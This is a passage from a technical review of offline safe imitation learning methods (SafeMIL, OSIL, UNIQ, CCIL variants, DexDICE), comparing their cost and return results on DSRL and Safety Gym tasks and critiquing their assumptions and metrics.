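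The experiments used 50 undesirable and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task, all from the DSRL data. Undesirable and safe trajectories both had high returns, but the undesirable ones had costs in the top quarter and the safe ones had costs in the bottom quarter. The table shows each method's average cost minus COptiDICE's, which had access to the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Cloning all unlabelled data | SafeDICE | Preference baseline | SafeMIL |
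|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

The preference baseline learns a reward that ranks unlabelled trajectories above undesirable ones. SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks, including all three with a speed limit. The speed-limit tasks may be the easiest to learn from such data, because their undesirable trajectories also had clearly higher returns than the safe ones, which suggests that they were simply faster. On Point Goal, safe and undesirable trajectories had almost the same return, and SafeMIL's lead was smaller.

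A policy with a value near zero can still be over budget, because COptiDICE's cost in the DSRL benchmark was on average more than twice the budget on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Subtracting that cost also inflates the ratios behind the paper's headline claim that SafeMIL was a median of 3.7 times better than the best baseline. On Ant, the ratio of 25.7 to 0.9 is about 30. If COptiDICE's cost there were 20, the actual costs would be 46 and 21, a ratio of 2.2.

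SafeMIL's worst trajectories still had high costs. On Point Button, its average cost was 10 lower than COptiDICE's, but the worst fifth of its trajectories had a cost 97 higher than COptiDICE's average.

### When the unlabelled data are not simply good or bad

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, who also wrote *SafeMIL*, object in *OSIL* (2026) that SafeDICE assumes unlabelled trajectories are either low-cost or high-cost, while real records also contain trajectories with costs in between. Whether this matters depends on why the costs differ. Suppose a third of the unlabelled trajectories cost 10, a third cost 60 and a third cost 110, and the undesirable set contains only the highest-cost kind. If the middle group behaves like the safe trajectories half the time and like the undesirable ones otherwise, subtracting the undesirable behaviour from the unlabelled data still recovers the safe behaviour.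 But if the middle group costs 60 because of a different danger, subtraction can leave the whole group in the data. The agent then imitates a mixture with an average cost of 35, which exceeds a budget of 25.

OSIL learns a cost function by comparing undesirable trajectories with unlabelled ones, much like SafeMIL, and then trains a cost critic on it. The policy minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

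The first term clones the unlabelled data, and the second penalises the estimated cost of the whole trajectory. OSIL uses cloning in place of the missing reward because it assumes that the unlabelled trajectories all have high returns. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a key limitation.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six DSRL tasks. It was safer overall than cloning, SafeDICE and two other baselines, but they didn't compare it with SafeMIL. SafeDICE performed about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. On Point Circle, all the methods became less safe as the undesirable set shrank from 50 trajectories to five, which they attribute to poorer coverage of undesirable behaviour.

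Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, criticise SafeDICE for imitating a mixture that may not be worth imitating. They had developed SIM earlier, and UNIQ applies a similar idea to recorded data. It solves

$$\min_\pi\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho^B}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r),$$

where $H$ rewards randomness in the policy and ψ keeps the learned reward $r$ from growing without limit. The reward should be low on undesirable behaviour and high on the agent's own, so the two minimisations cooperate, as SIM's classifier and policy do. Hoang and colleagues show that this is the same as moving the policy's visits as far as possible from the undesirable ones.

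Moving away from bad behaviour isn't enough to produce good behaviour, since a robot that stands still is also far from a reckless one. UNIQ therefore obtains its final policy by weighted cloning of the unlabelled data, which must still contain useful behaviour. Hoang and colleagues report that UNIQ consistently beat earlier methods on Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) gives the agent expert demonstrations as well as undesirable ones.

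None of these methods can learn the budget. OSIL's original problem includes a budget, but the training loss above doesn't. A designer who can accept a cost of 40 instead of 25 has no direct way to specify that.

### When the cost is known but the reward is not

An electric vehicle has sensors for battery level and temperature, but its designer may not know what limits experienced drivers observe or how they choose their routes. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024) study this situation in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*. They let their agents act in the environment and measure costs, and use the experts' average trajectory cost in place of the unknown budget.

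The basic problem combines GAIL with a price on cost:

$$\min_\pi\max_{D,\,\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln D]+\mathbb{E}_{E}[\ln(1-D)]+\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-J_C(E)\big)-\beta H(\pi),$$

where $E$ stands for the experts and the output of GAIL's discriminator $D$ serves as the reward. Shao and colleagues propose three ways to handle the cost:

- CCIL adjusts λ as PPO-Lagrangian does, with the experts' average cost as the budget.
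- MALM also adjusts λ on held-out data to minimise $\mathbb{E}[(A^R-\lambda c)^2]$. When costs are 0 or 1, the best λ for this loss is the average reward advantage of an unsafe step, which is the price at which such steps stop paying off on average.
- CVAG has no λ. It improves the imitation reward while the agent's cost is no higher than the experts', and otherwise only reduces cost.

They tested these methods on six Safety Gym tasks and six tasks with simulated walkers and swimmers. Each task had ten expert trajectories, and each method had five runs. The table summarises their results over all 12 tasks.

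| Method | Average return, relative to the experts | Tasks with no excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 83% | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 5 |
| IQ-Learn | 9% | 9 |
| LGAIL | 70% | 4 |
| CCIL | 73% | 5 |
| MALM | 75% | 6 |
| CVAG | 65% | 7 |

GAIL came closest to the experts' returns but exceeded their cost on every task. IQ-Learn, the imitation method on which UNIQ builds, usually stayed below the experts' cost because it learned to do very little. MALM had the best balance, though it still exceeded the experts' cost on half the tasks, mostly by less than 3 but by 13 on Car Button. LGAIL, an earlier method, needs an explicit cost limit. Shao and colleagues set this to 90% of the lowest cost among the expert trajectories, but LGAIL still exceeded the experts' average cost on eight tasks.

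The paper's combined score for return and cost is less reliable. On HalfCheetah, GAIL earned 95% of the experts' return and exceeded their cost of 547.5 by 392. The stated formula gives a score of 0.09, but the paper reports −5.91, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

The experts' average cost equals their budget only if they use all of it. If they average 20 because a higher cost would not increase their reward, their real limit could be 25 or 100, and an agent that copies the average may be stricter than necessary. If the experts exceed their budget, the agent learns to exceed it too. The average also doesn't show rare high costs. Experts who behave like policy B would give the agent a target of 20, although one in ten of their trajectories costs 110.

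### Separate experts for safety and performance

*DexDICE* uses two small sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other fast but possibly unsafe, plus a large unlabelled set. It avoids learning a cost function, on the grounds that many cost functions fit the same demonstrations. Instead, it solves

$$\min_\pi\;\text{KL}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^\pi(s,a)>0\;\text{ only where }\;\rho^S(s,a)>0,$$

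where $\rho^P$ comes from the fast demonstrations and $\rho^S$ now comes from the safe ones. The safe demonstrations determine where the agent may go but not how often. If a cautious driver uses a quick, safe passage only 5% of the time, the agent can use it every time.

The experiments covered all 38 DSRL tasks, with ten safe and ten fast trajectories for each. The last three columns show normalised return.

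| Method | Safe tasks | Safety-Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast demonstrations | 5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| TraC with estimated labels | 29 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

DemoDICE-S matches both where the safe experts go and how often they do things. It was safe on one more task than DexDICE but got much less reward, which supports the argument for using the safe data only as a boundary.

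A test on a real wheeled robot used 114 demonstrations that a person drove by joystick, including ten aggressive and ten cautious ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took about 17 seconds, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from only the safe demonstrations took 36 seconds and succeeded in eight trials. Ten trials are too few to show that DexDICE rarely fails.

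*DexDICE* proves that, with high probability, an ideal policy never enters the unsafe region. The proof assumes that every action in the safe demonstrations is safe wherever it occurs, which rules out learning a positive budget. If a safe trajectory may include 20 steps in a hazard, those steps fall inside the boundary of the safe region, and the constraint doesn't limit how often the agent repeats them. The trained policy also gives some probability to every action, so it can cross the boundary. Moving each proposed action back inside reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

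The method needs some overlap between safe and fast behaviour. In controlled tests, it performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations, or when at most 5% of the fast ones were also safe.

The methods also differ in how they treat dangers that no demonstration contains. SafeDICE and SafeMIL learn what to avoid from past failures, so they may treat a new kind of accident as harmless. DexDICE treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, which is more cautious but can leave the agent without a permitted action. For example, if a robot skids into a part of the room that no safe driver visited, the demonstrations don't show how to get out.
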